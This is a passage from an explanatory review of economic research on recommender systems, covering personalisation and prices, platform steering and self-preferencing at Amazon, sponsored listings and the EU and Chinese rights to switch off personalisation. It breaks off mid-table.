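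Kaye also had to guess how often searches end in a booking, because Expedia included far more of those searches in its data than normally occur and kept the true rate secret. He assumed 5 per cent, although the figures he cites from elsewhere are between 1 and 3.5 per cent, and he has yet to test other values. He estimated travellers' behaviour from only 2,262 searches and does not yet report standard errors, so it isn't clear whether either the gain or the loss is distinguishable from zero.

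Some simplifications probably make the price response look too small. For instance, the model keeps prices unchanged for hotels that rarely appear in the data. Other simplifications could make the response look too small or too large. The March 2025 results don't include what happens after travellers learn that the new list is different. If they came to trust it more, they might click on the top hotel without comparing it with others, which would let hotels charge more. The model also fixes the number of people who visit Expedia, although higher prices would presumably send some of them to other sites.

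The data are more than 13 years old. Expedia then had only a few facts about a traveller, such as the average price and star rating of her past bookings, while current recommenders can learn from long sequences of clicks and purchases. They should produce better matches than Kaye's did, and perhaps a larger price response. His study shows that repricing can plausibly outweigh a gain from better recommendations, but it is weak evidence that personal data make travellers worse off today.

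### How much data is too much

Calvano and colleagues simulated markets and reached a conclusion more favourable to consumers, which they summarise in their review. They created many competing products and a large population of buyers with varied tastes, then used those tastes to generate a mostly empty table of ratings. They trained a collaborative filter on the table and had it recommend one product to each buyer. The buyer could take it or inspect other products in random order, at a cost for each one. In the comparison market, buyers could only search at random.

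Recommendations raised buyers' expected utility by up to 6 per cent and prices by up to 16 per cent. They also concentrated sales on a few "superstar" products. Training the algorithm on data generated by its own recommendations concentrated sales further, but this effect was secondary. The benefits to consumers tended to outweigh the harm.

Prices rise in these simulations because Calvano and colleagues assume that the recommender changes which product a buyer inspects first but leaves the effort of inspecting each one unchanged. A buyer who likes the first product has little reason to look at a second, so its seller faces people who want her product and are unlikely to see a rival's. If the recommender made every product easier to inspect, people would compare more products and sellers would have to compete harder. Real recommenders probably do some of both, since a page of 48 chairs makes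 comparison easier while a single "top pick" discourages it.

In the simulations, consumer surplus also follows an inverted U as the algorithm gets more data. Consumers gain at first because matches improve, but beyond some point higher prices cost them more than the extra accuracy is worth. The worked example shows a crude version of this pattern, with consumer surplus highest when 60 per cent of visitors are well matched. The review gives no estimate of which side of the peak a real platform is on.

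Consumers were worse off overall when Calvano and colleagues removed personalisation entirely from their simulations, even though an inverted U might suggest that less of it is better for them. Recommending the same products to everyone lowered prices, but the harm from worse matches outweighed that gain. In Kaye's simulations, by contrast, consumers do better with the recommender that has no information about them.

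Differences in the value of personal data probably explain much of this disagreement. Calvano and colleagues gave their algorithm the correct form of buyers' preferences, so only a lack of data limited its accuracy, and personalisation could improve matches considerably. In Kaye's data, personalisation hardly improved matches, so consumers gained little to offset higher prices. The experiments at Wayfair and Netflix suggest that personalisation improves matches in practice, though only slightly at Wayfair.

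### Which side is scarce

In Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2025), in *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces*, the split between buyers and sellers depends on which there are more of. Each seller has one item, which costs nothing to supply, and posts a price before buyers arrive one by one. An item's value to a buyer is

value = (1 − ρ) × quality + ρ × fit

A product's quality is the same for every buyer, but its fit depends on the buyer's tastes. The parameter ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how much tastes differ. Buyers learn about quality from a public ranking, and about both quality and fit from personalised recommendations.

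Take ρ = 0.6, and let quality and fit each range from 0 to 100. In a very large market, the formulas of Besbes and colleagues give these averages:

| Market | Buyer gets, public ranking | Buyer gets, personalised | Seller gets, public ranking | Seller gets, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least as many buyers as items | 0 | 0 | 50 | 80 |
| Two items for every buyer | 50 | 80 | 5 | 5 |

Personalisation creates the same gain of 30 per purchase in both markets, but all of it goes to sellers when items are scarce and to buyers when buyers are scarce.

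In a large market with items to spare, a buyer can always find several that suit her almost perfectly. If one seller charges extra for a good fit, she can buy something that fits nearly as well from another. When items are scarce, each seller can hold out for a high price, knowing that a buyer who loves the item will eventually come along.

This depends on buyers being able to see, without effort, how well every available item suits them. Otherwise, having plenty of products doesn't guarantee low prices. Products aren't scarce in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, yet prices rise because each buyer sees only one recommendation and finding alternatives takes effort.

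The model also switches from one extreme to the other more sharply than real markets would. Sellers take the whole gain when there are exactly as many buyers as items, and buyers take it when there are slightly more items than buyers. Real markets will mostly fall in between, but the result is still a reasonable guide to where prices should respond most. A hotel on the weekend of a big festival has a fixed number of rooms and plenty of people who want them, so it can charge for a good match. A maker of phone cases is less able to do this, because it and its competitors can produce as many as people will buy.

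### Sellers with their own websites

Hotels also sell rooms on their own websites, and many brands that sell through Amazon have their own shops. *Selling on Recommender Platforms* (Karle, Preuss and Reisinger, 2026) models sales through both the platform and the seller's own channel, and finds that better recommendations can lower prices.

Customers who come to a seller directly haven't had a recommender's help, so the product suits them less well on average and they are more sensitive to price. In the model, better recommendations on the platform can increase the competitive pressure on sellers' direct channels, and sellers respond by cutting prices. Presumably the better recommendations draw away customers who would have bought directly, and the seller wants to keep them because direct sales carry no commission.

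Karle and colleagues find that higher commissions can lead sellers to lower their prices rather than pass the cost on to buyers. A higher commission makes customers who buy directly more valuable to a seller, and these customers respond most to a low price.

The result comes from the assumption that sellers use their prices to balance demand between two channels. It should matter most for hotel chains and established brands, which make a large share of their sales directly. It does little to help people who buy from someone who sells only on Etsy. Kaye's model leaves this effect out because it holds fixed what hotels do outside Expedia. If direct bookings matter as much as this theory implies, Kaye may have overestimated how much hotels would raise their prices.

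### Algorithms designed for buyers

In the worked example, buyers were better off when the recommender showed nothing priced above 7. *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Recommendations* (Ichihashi and Smolin, 2023) works out the best rule of this kind for buyers. The algorithm can use both the price and what the product is worth to the buyer. The buyer finds out about the product only if the algorithm recommends it, and the seller knows the rule when she sets her price.

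Recommending every product worth more than its price serves the buyer well once the price is set, but it does nothing to stop the seller from setting a high price. If the algorithm knew the seller's cost, it could do much better by recommending the product only at a price equal to that cost. In the worked example, the price limit would then be 0 instead of 7, and buyers would get the full 10. But if the seller's cost turned out to be even slightly above the limit, she would sell nothing and everyone would lose.

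When the algorithm doesn't know the cost, the best rule compares the price with an adjusted value. The adjustment depends on which costs and values are likely. If both are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the formula simplifies to

adjusted value = 25 + (true value / 4)

and the algorithm recommends the product if the adjusted value is at least as high as the price. This rule makes mistakes on purpose. A product worth 80 has an adjusted value of 45, so at a price of 50 the algorithm hides it, even though the buyer would gain 30. A product worth 20 has an adjusted value of 30, so at a price of 28 the algorithm recommends it, and the buyer loses 8. It is still sensible for her to follow the recommendations, because products recommended at 28 are worth 56 to her on average.

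These mistakes make sales depend more on price, which pushes sellers to charge less:

| Seller's cost | Price if the algorithm recommends anything worth its price | Price under the buyer-optimal rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25 |
| 20 | 60 | 35 |
| 40 | 70 | 45 |

Averaged over all costs and values, the buyer's expected gain doubles from about 4.2 to 8.3 and the seller's falls from about 8.3 to 4.2, so the total is unchanged in this example. Under the buyer-optimal rule, sellers with costs above 50 drop out, those with costs between about 33 and 50 sell less, and those with lower costs sell more.

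Ichihashi and Smolin also consider a seller who can charge different groups of buyers different prices. In their model, the algorithm adapts its rule to each group, and the average price, total consumer surplus and profits stay the same, whereas under the usual theory such pricing can change profits and consumer surplus a great deal. Prices vary more between groups, and under some conditions this spreads the surplus more evenly among buyers. They say in their introduction that most of the results carry over to markets with several competing sellers.

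The rule works because the algorithm controls what the buyer sees and will hide products she would have liked. If she could search for the product herself, she would sometimes buy it at the higher price, which would weaken the threat to the seller. Ichihashi and Smolin suggest that their model applies to AI assistants, which currently get most of their revenue from users. If many people let an assistant do their shopping, it might have enough influence over sales to make such a threat credible, provided it told them fairly little about what it had left out.

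### When rewards for low prices raise them

Real platforms use milder rewards for low prices. Amazon names price as one of the signals in its product search, and in October 2024 Etsy began prioritising American listings with shipping charges below $6. Li, Yu and Zhang (2026) give both examples in *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* and show that such rewards can make every product more expensive.

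Buyers in their model look at one product at a time, paying a cost for each one after the first, until they find something good enough. The platform's rule is the same for everyone and affects which product they see next. The most profitable price satisfies

price − cost = 1 / (β + h)

If a seller raises her price by 1, she loses a proportion β of her visits and a proportion h of purchases among the people who still visit. A stronger reward for low prices means a higher β.

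Suppose β is 0 and h is 0.05, so the seller adds 20 to her cost. If the platform raises β to 0.01 and h stays the same, she adds only about 17. But h may fall. The reward directs more visits to cheap products, and if these are also worse, a buyer who turns down an offer can expect less from the next one. Buyers then become less choosy, so sellers lose fewer purchases when they raise their prices. If h fell to 0.03, the seller would add 25, more than before the platform introduced the reward.

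The result holds only if products differ a lot in quality and the better ones cost more. If all products are equally good, rewarding low prices does lower them. Searching must also take a fair amount of effort, since someone who can easily look at many products doesn't depend much on which one comes next.

The differences in quality may need to be very large. Li and colleagues work out exactly when both prices rise in a simple market with two types of product. Visitors must buy the better product more than about 92 per cent of the time when they see it, and the worse one less than about 8 per cent of the time. The seller of the better product would also be adding at least 11 times as much to her cost as the other seller. They show that the effect can occur in other markets too, but this case suggests that it is uncommon. A platform that rewards low prices among similar products, such as phone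 chargers, is therefore unlikely to push prices up.

Rewarding quality works better in their model. When products have the same cost and the same spread of tastes, favouring better products makes the next product a buyer would see more attractive, so buyers become choosier and sellers cut their prices or leave them unchanged. This doesn't always hold when some products suit many people slightly and others suit a few people very well. In one such example, rewarding the best products helped consumers as long as advertising stayed fixed. Once sellers adjusted their advertising, consumers lost slightly, because sellers of another good product advertised less and an inferior product gained visits.

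The average price buyers pay is a poor measure of how sellers change their prices, because it also depends on which products people buy. Even where rewarding quality helps buyers, the average can rise while the price of every product falls, because more of them buy the better, more expensive product. At Wayfair, people who saw personalised rankings paid 0.5 per cent more on average than people who didn't, although every product cost the same for both groups. To find out whether personalisation makes sellers raise their prices, researchers would need to track the same products' prices before and after a platform changed its recommender, and compare them with the prices of similar products on a platform that didn't.

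## When the platform recommends what pays it most

A platform can steer buyers, which means recommending what earns the platform more instead of what suits the buyer best. Peitz and Sobolev, in *Inflated Recommendations*, quote a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon changed its search ranking in 2018 to boost products that were more profitable for the company. Until then it had mainly shown the most relevant and best-selling listings.

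### Why a platform's interest differs from the buyer's

Many marketplaces charge sellers a percentage of the price. With a commission of 15 per cent, the platform earns $3 from a $20 lamp and $6 from a $40 lamp. Suppose 10 in 100 visitors would buy the $20 lamp if it were listed first, and 6 in 100 would buy the $40 lamp if that were listed first. The platform earns $30 per hundred visitors by promoting the cheaper lamp and $36 by promoting the more expensive one, so it promotes the lamp that fewer people would buy. If only 4 in 100 would buy the $40 lamp, the platform would earn $24 from it and would put the cheaper lamp first.

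Commissions are only one source of conflict. A retailer that sets its own prices, like Wayfair, earns a bigger margin on some products than on others. A marketplace with its own brands keeps the whole margin on those sales. It can also favour sellers who pay for its delivery service, or sell places in the ranking.

The most immediate restraint is that a platform earns no commission on a product nobody buys. It also wants customers to come back, which may be why the retailer that Donnelly and his colleagues studied gave profit only a limited weight in its rankings. This second restraint is weaker for things people rarely buy, such as cars, and it depends on customers noticing poor recommendations. Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) point out in *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems* that a customer never sees the list that would have suited her best, so she can't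 easily tell when the platform has shown her a worse one.

### Recommending a product to the wrong people

A firm can gain by recommending a product to people who won't like it, even if everyone knows it does this. In Peitz and Sobolev's model, a firm sells one product to two kinds of buyer and can't charge them different prices. *Picky* buyers will either love the product or dislike it, and can't tell which before they buy. *Flexible* buyers all like it fairly well. The firm knows which picky buyers will love the product, and they rely on its recommendation.

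Suppose a product costs 75 to supply. It is worth 110 to a picky buyer it suits, 30 to a picky buyer it doesn't suit, and 100 to a flexible buyer. There are 140 buyers of each kind, and the product suits half of the picky ones. If the firm recommends the product to only those 70 of the picky buyers, its most profitable price is 100. It then sells to them and to all 140 flexible buyers, earning 25 from each of the 210, or 5,250 in total. The 70 picky buyers would have paid 110, so each of them gains 10.

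The firm can take that gain for itself by making its recommendations less reliable. Suppose it also recommends the product to 10 of the 70 picky buyers it doesn't suit. A picky buyer who gets a recommendation now has a 7 in 8 chance of a good match, so on average the product is worth

(7/8 × 110) + (1/8 × 30) = 100

to her, and she is still willing to pay 100. The firm makes 10 more sales and its profit rises to 5,500. Each of the 10 badly matched buyers pays 100 for something worth 30. Their combined loss of 700 cancels out the gain of the 70 buyers who got a good match. Total welfare is 450 lower than with accurate recommendations, because the firm has spent 75 on each of 10 products that are worth only 30 to the people who get them.

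Peitz and Sobolev call these inflated recommendations. They occur only when the firm has both picky and flexible buyers. If all buyers were picky, the firm would do better to recommend the product accurately and charge 110, and if all were flexible, recommendations wouldn't matter.

The result is the same when a platform makes the recommendations and a separate seller sets the price. If a regulator forbids the platform to recommend the product to people it doesn't suit, the effect depends on how many buyers are picky. In the table, people can also buy from the seller's own website, which is worth 10 less to them because it is less convenient.

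| Buyers | Total welfare without a ban | Total welfare with a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 140 picky, 420 flexible | 12,500 | 12,950 |
| 140 picky, 140 flexible | 5,500 | 4,550 |

When most buyers are flexible, the ban works as intended. The price stays at 100, nobody gets a bad recommendation, and the well-matched picky buyers keep their gain of 10.

When half the buyers are picky, the ban does more harm than good. The platform now earns most by taking all the profit from sales to picky buyers at 110, and the seller makes its own profit by selling to flexible buyers through its website for 90. The inconvenience to those 140 flexible buyers costs 1,400 in total, which is more than the 450 that the ban saves.

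Even so, the ban never leaves buyers as a group worse off in this model, because without it the firm already takes everything they would have gained. Capping the platform's fees without regulating its recommendations would make inflated recommendations more common. The best rule would require accurate recommendations at one specified price and allow only uninformative ones at any other. But the regulator would need to know the seller's costs and what the product is worth to each kind of buyer to choose that price.

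The model assumes that buyers know exactly how unreliable the recommendations are. If buyers trusted the recommendations too much, they would lose on average instead of breaking even. The model also leaves out returns. A shop that gave full refunds would gain little from inflated recommendations, because badly matched buyers would send the product back. Return rates at Wayfair show no sign that its recommendations are much inflated.

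### Rankings built for profit, sales and consumers

How much steering harms buyers depends on how far the most profitable list differs from the list that is best for them. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022) compares the two lists using the same Expedia data as Kaye. In the randomly ordered searches, a higher position gained more bookings for cheaper hotels than for expensive ones, and more for generally appealing hotels than for unappealing ones. A platform that fills the top of its list with expensive, unappealing hotels therefore loses bookings.

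Greminger then fitted a structural model and simulated different rankings. The table compares each one with a random order. The consumer surplus figures are for people who book a hotel.

| Ranking | Bookings | Average price | Platform revenue | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expedia's own | +1.8% | −0.4% | +1.4% | +$2.15 |
| Built for consumers | +12.1% | −5.5% | +5.9% | +$12.20 |
| Built for revenue | +9.8% | +0.7% | +10.5% | +$9.30 |

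Greminger also uses the consumer ranking to maximise bookings, because the two aims nearly coincide. The revenue ranking gives travellers about three-quarters of the gain they would get from the consumer ranking. Switching to the consumer ranking would reduce the platform's revenue by about 4 per cent. Both rankings do better than Expedia's own for travellers and for the platform, which suggests that travellers would have gained more from a better algorithm than from one less geared to the platform's revenue. But Greminger tested his rankings on the simulated travellers he designed them for, whereas Expedia didn't design its ranking for those travellers, so the comparison probably overstates the advantage of his rankings.

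Two earlier studies of the same data found more conflict between revenue and travellers' interests. According to Greminger, Raluca Ursu found that ranking hotels by their value to travellers would reduce revenue in three of four destinations, and Compiani and colleagues found that ranking them by revenue would substantially harm consumers. Their models assume that travellers know about every hotel on the list from the start, and that clicking on a lower one takes more effort. In Greminger's model, travellers discover hotels further down only by scrolling. His model better reproduces how quickly bookings fall further down the list, which is a good reason to prefer it here, although the other kind fits clicks better.

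These modelling choices can greatly change the estimated cost of searching. Greminger's estimates imply that clicking on a hotel costs a traveller well under a dollar in effort, whereas Kaye's estimate for the first click is $99. Changing one of Greminger's assumptions also shifts his search-cost estimates, but he found that it has little effect on the conflict between the rankings.

Zhang and colleagues measured the conflict with an experiment on a telecommunications company's video-on-demand service. For six months, the company showed more than 600,000 households a new row of 15 films in random order. Some households paid the normal prices and others got a discount averaging 25 per cent. People were less sensitive to price for the first two films in the row, which gives the company a reason to put films with high margins there.

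The researchers used these results to simulate 1,000 random sets of 15 films. Ordering the films for profit gave consumers 8.4 per cent less surplus on average than ordering them for consumers, and 28.7 per cent less in the worst set. It also left total welfare 2.1 per cent below its maximum on average, and 12.2 per cent below in the worst set. Ordering the films for consumers would have cost the company 7.2 per cent of its profit.

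However, the profit ordering left consumers about as well off as a list of bestsellers or of the highest-rated films. A customer used to a bestseller list would therefore have no reason to leave if the company switched to ordering films for profit. Wanting to keep customers may stop a platform from making its list noticeably worse, but it gives the platform much less reason to share the benefits of a better one.

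There is some evidence that people learn. The difference in price sensitivity came mainly from the first four months, after which households seem to have realised that the first films in the row were nothing special. But the row produced only 2,238 sales, so this finding is fairly uncertain.

Both studies find a moderate conflict. Consumers get about three-quarters of the possible gain from ranking hotels well, and over nine-tenths of the possible surplus from films. These shares aren't directly comparable because the hotel figure leaves out what travellers would gain from a random list. Both studies hold prices fixed, and neither includes the platform's own brands or sponsored places, which give it a stronger reason to favour particular products.

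### The platform's own products

Amazon itself makes about 40 per cent of the sales on its marketplace, according to *Recommender Systems and Competitive Harm*, a report for Norway's competition authority by Garcia Pires, Mardan and Tremblay (2025). A platform that sells its own products may favour them over other sellers' products, a practice known as self-preferencing. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in September 2023, alleging that the company places its own products above ones it "knows are of better quality" (quoted in Waldfogel, 2024).

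For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) had volunteers install a browser extension that recorded their Amazon search results. Amazon's own brands, such as Amazon Basics, ranked higher than products with similar observable features. The extra prominence was 30 to 60 per cent of what Amazon gives sponsored products.

Garcia Pires and colleagues describe a larger study by Waldfogel, covering 8 million search results. Amazon's products ranked 24 places higher, on average, than similar products from other sellers. This advantage shrank after the European Union designated Amazon a "gatekeeper" in September 2023, which made it subject to a ban on self-preferencing. The timing suggests that Amazon had been favouring its own products, though it may instead have demoted products that deserved their places to avoid trouble. Garcia Pires and colleagues also describe a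 study by Jürgensmeier and Skiera of products' visibility across the whole site in three countries, which found little evidence of favouritism.

These comparisons are difficult because researchers can't observe everything that makes a product good. Two phone chargers may have the same price and rating, but if customers return one of them less often, it should probably rank higher. Waldfogel warns that such hidden differences can make a fair ranking look biased. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) avoid this problem in principle by defining a ranking as biased if a different order could make buyers better off without making sellers worse off, or the reverse. Under this definition, Amazon could put its own charger first without bias if it was the best value.

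*e-Commerce platforms and self-preferencing* (Etro, 2023) argues that self-preferencing rarely harms consumers. Amazon gives up a commission whenever its own product displaces another seller's, so it should usually promote its own only when that product sells more or costs less to supply. The argument is reasonable but has exceptions. Suppose Amazon earns $4 on its own charger and a $3 commission on an independent seller's. If 8 in 100 shoppers would buy Amazon's and 10 in 100 would buy the other, Amazon earns $32 by promoting its own and $30 by promoting the independent seller's. Promoting its own earns Amazon $2 more, but two fewer shoppers find a charger they want and the independent seller loses up to ten sales.

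Amazon also steers buyers between sellers of an identical product. These sellers often share one product page, and Amazon chooses one of them as the Featured Offer, which gets the main buy button. *Entry Into Two-Sided Markets Shaped By Platform-Guided Search* (Lee and Musolff, 2023) estimates that 34 per cent of buyers consider only this offer. Amazon's choice depends heavily on price. A seller who cuts her price by 1 per cent is about 20 per cent more likely to win the button.

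This makes sellers compete harder. Lee and Musolff estimate that a 1 per cent price increase reduces a seller's sales by 11 per cent with recommendations and 8 per cent without them. Her profit margin falls from 12.5 to about 9 per cent of the price, by the pricing formula used for hotels. Buyers pay less and buy more. A small shop that resells the same charger as twenty others earns a thin margin and can't reach a third of buyers unless it wins the button.

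In a 2021 version of the paper, Lee and Musolff thought self-preferencing would most plausibly do harm by discouraging new sellers from entering. Garcia Pires and colleagues report that the latest version finds that Amazon does favour its own offers for the button, but that this doesn't deter many sellers from entering. This is moderately reassuring for small sellers, though those who stay may still earn less. A potter who sells her own mugs has no rival offers on her page, so biased search results could hurt her more than a biased choice of Featured Offer.

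### Changing the Featured Offer at Amazon UK

Amazon can also favour sellers who use its delivery service. Offers that qualify for Prime, its fast-delivery membership, often come from sellers who pay Amazon to store and ship their goods. After an investigation by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, Amazon agreed that from 3 May 2024 it would stop using Prime eligibility to choose the Featured Offer on its British site.

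Cai, Han and Gu (2025), in *Platform Recommendation Algorithms, Niche Market Entry, and Quality Competition*, compared popular products on the British site with similar products on the American one, where the rule didn't change, for 40 days before and after that date. Offers without Prime won the button more often, as the regulator intended. The other changes, relative to the American site, were small:

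| Outcome on the British site | Change |
|---|---|
| Clicks per product | +0.9% |
| Sales rank | 2.6% worse |
| Number of offers per product | −0.5% |
| Price of the Featured Offer | −0.3% |
| Featured Offers that arrive within five days | −1.4 percentage points |

Cai and colleagues conclude that people bought less because the Featured Offers had become cheaper but slower to arrive. The evidence for slower delivery is fairly direct, but the evidence that people bought less is weak because it relies on worse sales ranks. A sales rank compares a product with others on the same site, so the ranks wouldn't have changed if every product had sold 10 per cent less. The worse ranks could instead mean that popular products lost sales to less popular ones.

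Changes this small could also have other causes. Mother's Day fell in the second 40-day period in America but in neither period in Britain. Amazon had also promised to let sellers negotiate Prime delivery rates with independent carriers and to stop using rival sellers' data to its own advantage, so the study can't isolate the effect of the new Featured Offer rule.

In response, sellers whose offers had ranked lowest listed about 6 per cent more products within a category, while those whose offers had ranked highest listed 3 per cent fewer. The low-ranked sellers moved towards products with fewer clicks, lower sales and worse ratings. Products rated 4.5 stars or more lost about 1 per cent of their offers, while those rated 3 stars or less gained about 12 per cent, though very few products had such low ratings.

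Cai and colleagues describe this as a move into niche markets, but a phone charger with a three-star rating isn't a niche product and may just be a bad one. The low-ranked sellers weren't necessarily small, either, and the study doesn't report results by seller size. Small sellers who ship their own goods should have gained from the rule, since they could now win the button without Prime. Other small sellers may have lost sales to them, or to competitors who cut prices.

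### Paying for a place in the list

A seller whose product ranks low can often buy a better place. Shops usually sell sponsored places by auction and charge for each click. The most a seller can afford to bid for a click is

profit per sale × chance that a click leads to a sale

Suppose a small lampmaker and a well-known brand both earn $12 per lamp. When people search for "desk lamp", 4 per cent of clicks on the small maker's lamp lead to a sale, compared with 8 per cent for the brand's, which has thousands of reviews. The small maker can bid up to 48 cents per click and the brand up to 96 cents, so the brand wins. But if someone searches for "brass lamp with a switch on the cord", and the small maker sells exactly that, perhaps 15 per cent of clicks lead to a sale. She can then bid up to $1.80 and will probably outbid the brand.

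Sponsored places are therefore most useful to small sellers with unusual products that people search for specifically. A small seller of ordinary lamps will often lose the auction to a bigger one. The auction serves buyers well when sellers win because they have a high chance of making a sale, which often reflects a good match, and less well when they win because of high profit margins.

Small sellers may also gain more from a high position. Greminger notes that studies of search advertising found larger benefits for smaller or less prominent advertisers, and the reason is presumably that people would find a famous brand anyway. Advertising can also help with the cold-start problem. If a shop needs about 50 clicks to learn who likes an unusual lamp, the lamp's maker can buy those clicks for $30 at 60 cents each. If the recommender learns from them, it may then show the lamp to the right people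 for free.

As with Meta's ads, however, the platform keeps much of the benefit. If the small lampmaker wins a place for "desk lamp" at 40 cents a click and needs 25 clicks to make one sale, the clicks cost her $10 of her $12 profit. Sponsored places also push unpaid results down the page. A seller whose lamp used to come third for free may have to pay to stay there, and so spend more on advertising without selling more lamps.

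## Letting people switch personalisation off by law

In China and the European Union, a shopper who thinks a platform's recommendations serve the platform more than her has the legal right to make it stop using her data to choose what she sees. The laws in both places still allow platforms to personalise what everyone else sees.

### The Chinese and European rules

China's rules took effect on 1 March 2022 and apply to recommendation services of any size. Article 17, as translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), requires companies either to offer users recommendations that don't target their individual characteristics or to give them a convenient way to turn recommendations off. Which option a company chooses could matter to sellers, because an untargeted list of popular products probably concentrates sales more than unaided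 searching does. Companies must also let users choose or delete the labels the algorithm attached to them.

The penalties in these rules are small. A company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000), unless another law sets the penalty. China's Personal Information Protection Law gives people a similar right for automated marketing and allows much larger fines.

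Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one option "not based on profiling" for each recommender system they use. These platforms include Amazon, AliExpress, Temu, Shein, Zalando and Booking.com. Profiling means automated use of personal data to assess things such as someone's interests, behaviour or location. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reports that ChatGPT joined the list of covered services as a search engine in August 2026, so the duty may also apply to some AI shopping assistants. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that Article 38 also covers personalised advertisements, because recommender systems choose them.

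Article 27 requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language, along with any options for changing them, and to make those options easy to reach, as DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* explains. But platforms needn't list every parameter or say how much weight each one gets, according to the law firm Freshfields. A seller might learn that price and delivery speed affect her ranking, but not how much a price cut would raise it.

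### Amazon's challenge

Amazon asked the EU's General Court to suspend its duty under Article 38 while it challenged the law, and the court refused in September 2023, as Agence Europe reported. Amazon then lost the main case in November 2025. The General Court's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025) sets out Amazon's arguments and the court's replies, which concern many of the same issues as the economic research.

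Amazon argued that the option harms customers by making it harder to find products they would like. The court replied that the option cannot harm consumers, because anyone who dislikes the results can switch back. This is a good argument if shoppers know what they are missing, but it is weaker if they never see the list that would have suited them best.

Amazon also argued that personalisation promotes small and medium-sized businesses, and that without it the company would have to promote better-known ones. Its economic study had found that personalisation helps sell niche products. The court pointed out that large companies can make niche products too, so selling more of them doesn't necessarily help small sellers. It added that Amazon had not explained why shoppers couldn't find niche products by searching with specific criteria.

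The court was right that niche and small are different, but some direct evidence supports Amazon's claim about small sellers. At Wayfair, personalised rankings raised less experienced sellers' revenue by an estimated 3 to 4 per cent. Searching by criteria also helps mainly buyers who already know what they want. The judgment doesn't settle the economic question, because Amazon had to show that the law was manifestly inappropriate, and the court held that even a rule favouring large sellers over small ones wouldn't by itself violate Amazon's freedom to run its business.

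Amazon has appealed to the EU's highest court, and the Commission has cross-appealed. Zalando lost a similar challenge in September 2025 and has also appealed. Peers listed both cases as undecided in October 2026.

### Enforcement so far

The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Its large fines against shopping platforms have been over illegal products, not over failing to let users switch personalisation off. The Law Society of Ireland's *AliExpress handed €550 million DSA fine* (2026) reports that AliExpress was fined that amount in July 2026, partly because it had poorly assessed how its recommenders affected the spread of such products. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu was fined €200 million and must now assess the same effect of its own recommenders.

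The Commission has mostly negotiated over the option itself. AliExpress made a binding commitment in June 2025 to give users a "user-friendly option" over personalisation in each of its recommender systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025). The commitments last five years, and an independent trustee reports on them. Chapman (2025), in *Lessons From AliExpress’ Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act*, objects that "user-friendly" sets no measurable goal. A regulator could set one based on the number of clicks needed to reach the switch, or the share of people who can find it within a minute.

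In February 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into Shein that covers its recommenders. DW reports that one of the issues is the requirement to offer an easily accessible option without profiling. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) has complained that YouTube makes its version of this option counter-intuitive and hard to reach.

### How many people use the option

There seems to be no public data on how many shoppers use the Chinese or European option, or what happens to their purchases afterwards. Evidence from other settings suggests that the number who use it depends mostly on how the company asks.

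When Apple's prompt made iPhone users answer yes or no, 80 to 85 per cent refused tracking. From 2010, American advertisers put a small icon on targeted ads that people could click to opt out. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) found that only 0.23 per cent of ad views on one exchange came from people who had opted out. The two choices weren't identical, but differences in people's attitudes can hardly explain a gap this large.

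Opinion polls are closer to Apple's result. The campaign group People v. Big Tech (2024) commissioned a YouGov poll of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland. It reports that 61 per cent wanted social media companies to stop profiling people by default and 9 per cent opposed this. The question was not about shopping, and respondents did not have to give anything up when they answered.

Website owners behave similarly when they can refuse to let AI companies train on their pages. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) finds that most make no choice, and that software companies' default settings account for 15 to 78 per cent of refusals. We can therefore infer little about whether people like personalisation from low use of a hidden switch or high refusal under a default. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) describes how companies have made California's opt-out from the sale of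 personal data hard to find and have nudged people away from using it. The EU's board of data protection authorities, the EDPB (2025), advises platforms to present the options equally and not to nudge users towards profiling.

### Why people who opt out are a poor guide

Suppose a platform did publish the purchases of people who had opted out. The figures would still be hard to interpret, because these people chose to opt out. Take 100 shoppers, of whom 10 care a lot about privacy. Those 10 buy little on the platform and mostly use search:

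| | Privacy-minded shoppers | Other shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10 | 90 |
| Spending per person with personalisation | 50 | 100 |
| Spending per person without it | 49 | 90 |

If the 10 opt out, they spend 49 each while everyone else spends 100. Opting out has cut their spending by 2 per cent, from 50, but an analyst who simply compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that it cuts spending by 51 per cent. In an experiment that switched personalisation off for people at random, average spending would be 85.9 with it off and 95 with it on, a fall of about 10 per cent. That figure is correct for the whole population, but it is about five times too high for the people who use the option.

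Comparing the same people before and after they opt out would help, but they may opt out when their shopping is changing anyway. Someone who has just finished furnishing a flat may switch off sofa recommendations, but would have bought fewer sofas regardless. Selection can also work the other way, because people who find the setting may be heavy users who know the app well and have more to lose by opting out.

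The same example shows why the default matters. Under an opt-out rule, the 10 switch personalisation off and total spending falls by 10 out of 9,500, or 0.1 per cent. Under an opt-in rule, personalisation is off until people turn it on. If only 10 of the other 90 do so, spending falls by 810, or 8.5 per cent, although nobody's tastes have changed and everyone has the same choice. An opt-in rule would probably also hurt some groups more than others. Newcomers to Alibaba depended on the personalised page more than most users, and they may be among the least likely to look for a setting.

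### From an experiment to a ban

Unlike an opt-in rule, a ban would leave nobody able to turn personalisation back on. Unlike an experiment, it would also give sellers, platforms and shoppers reason to change what they do. The table shows whether each change would be likely to make the losses larger or smaller than those measured in a short experiment.

| What would change | Loss to buyers | Loss to small sellers |
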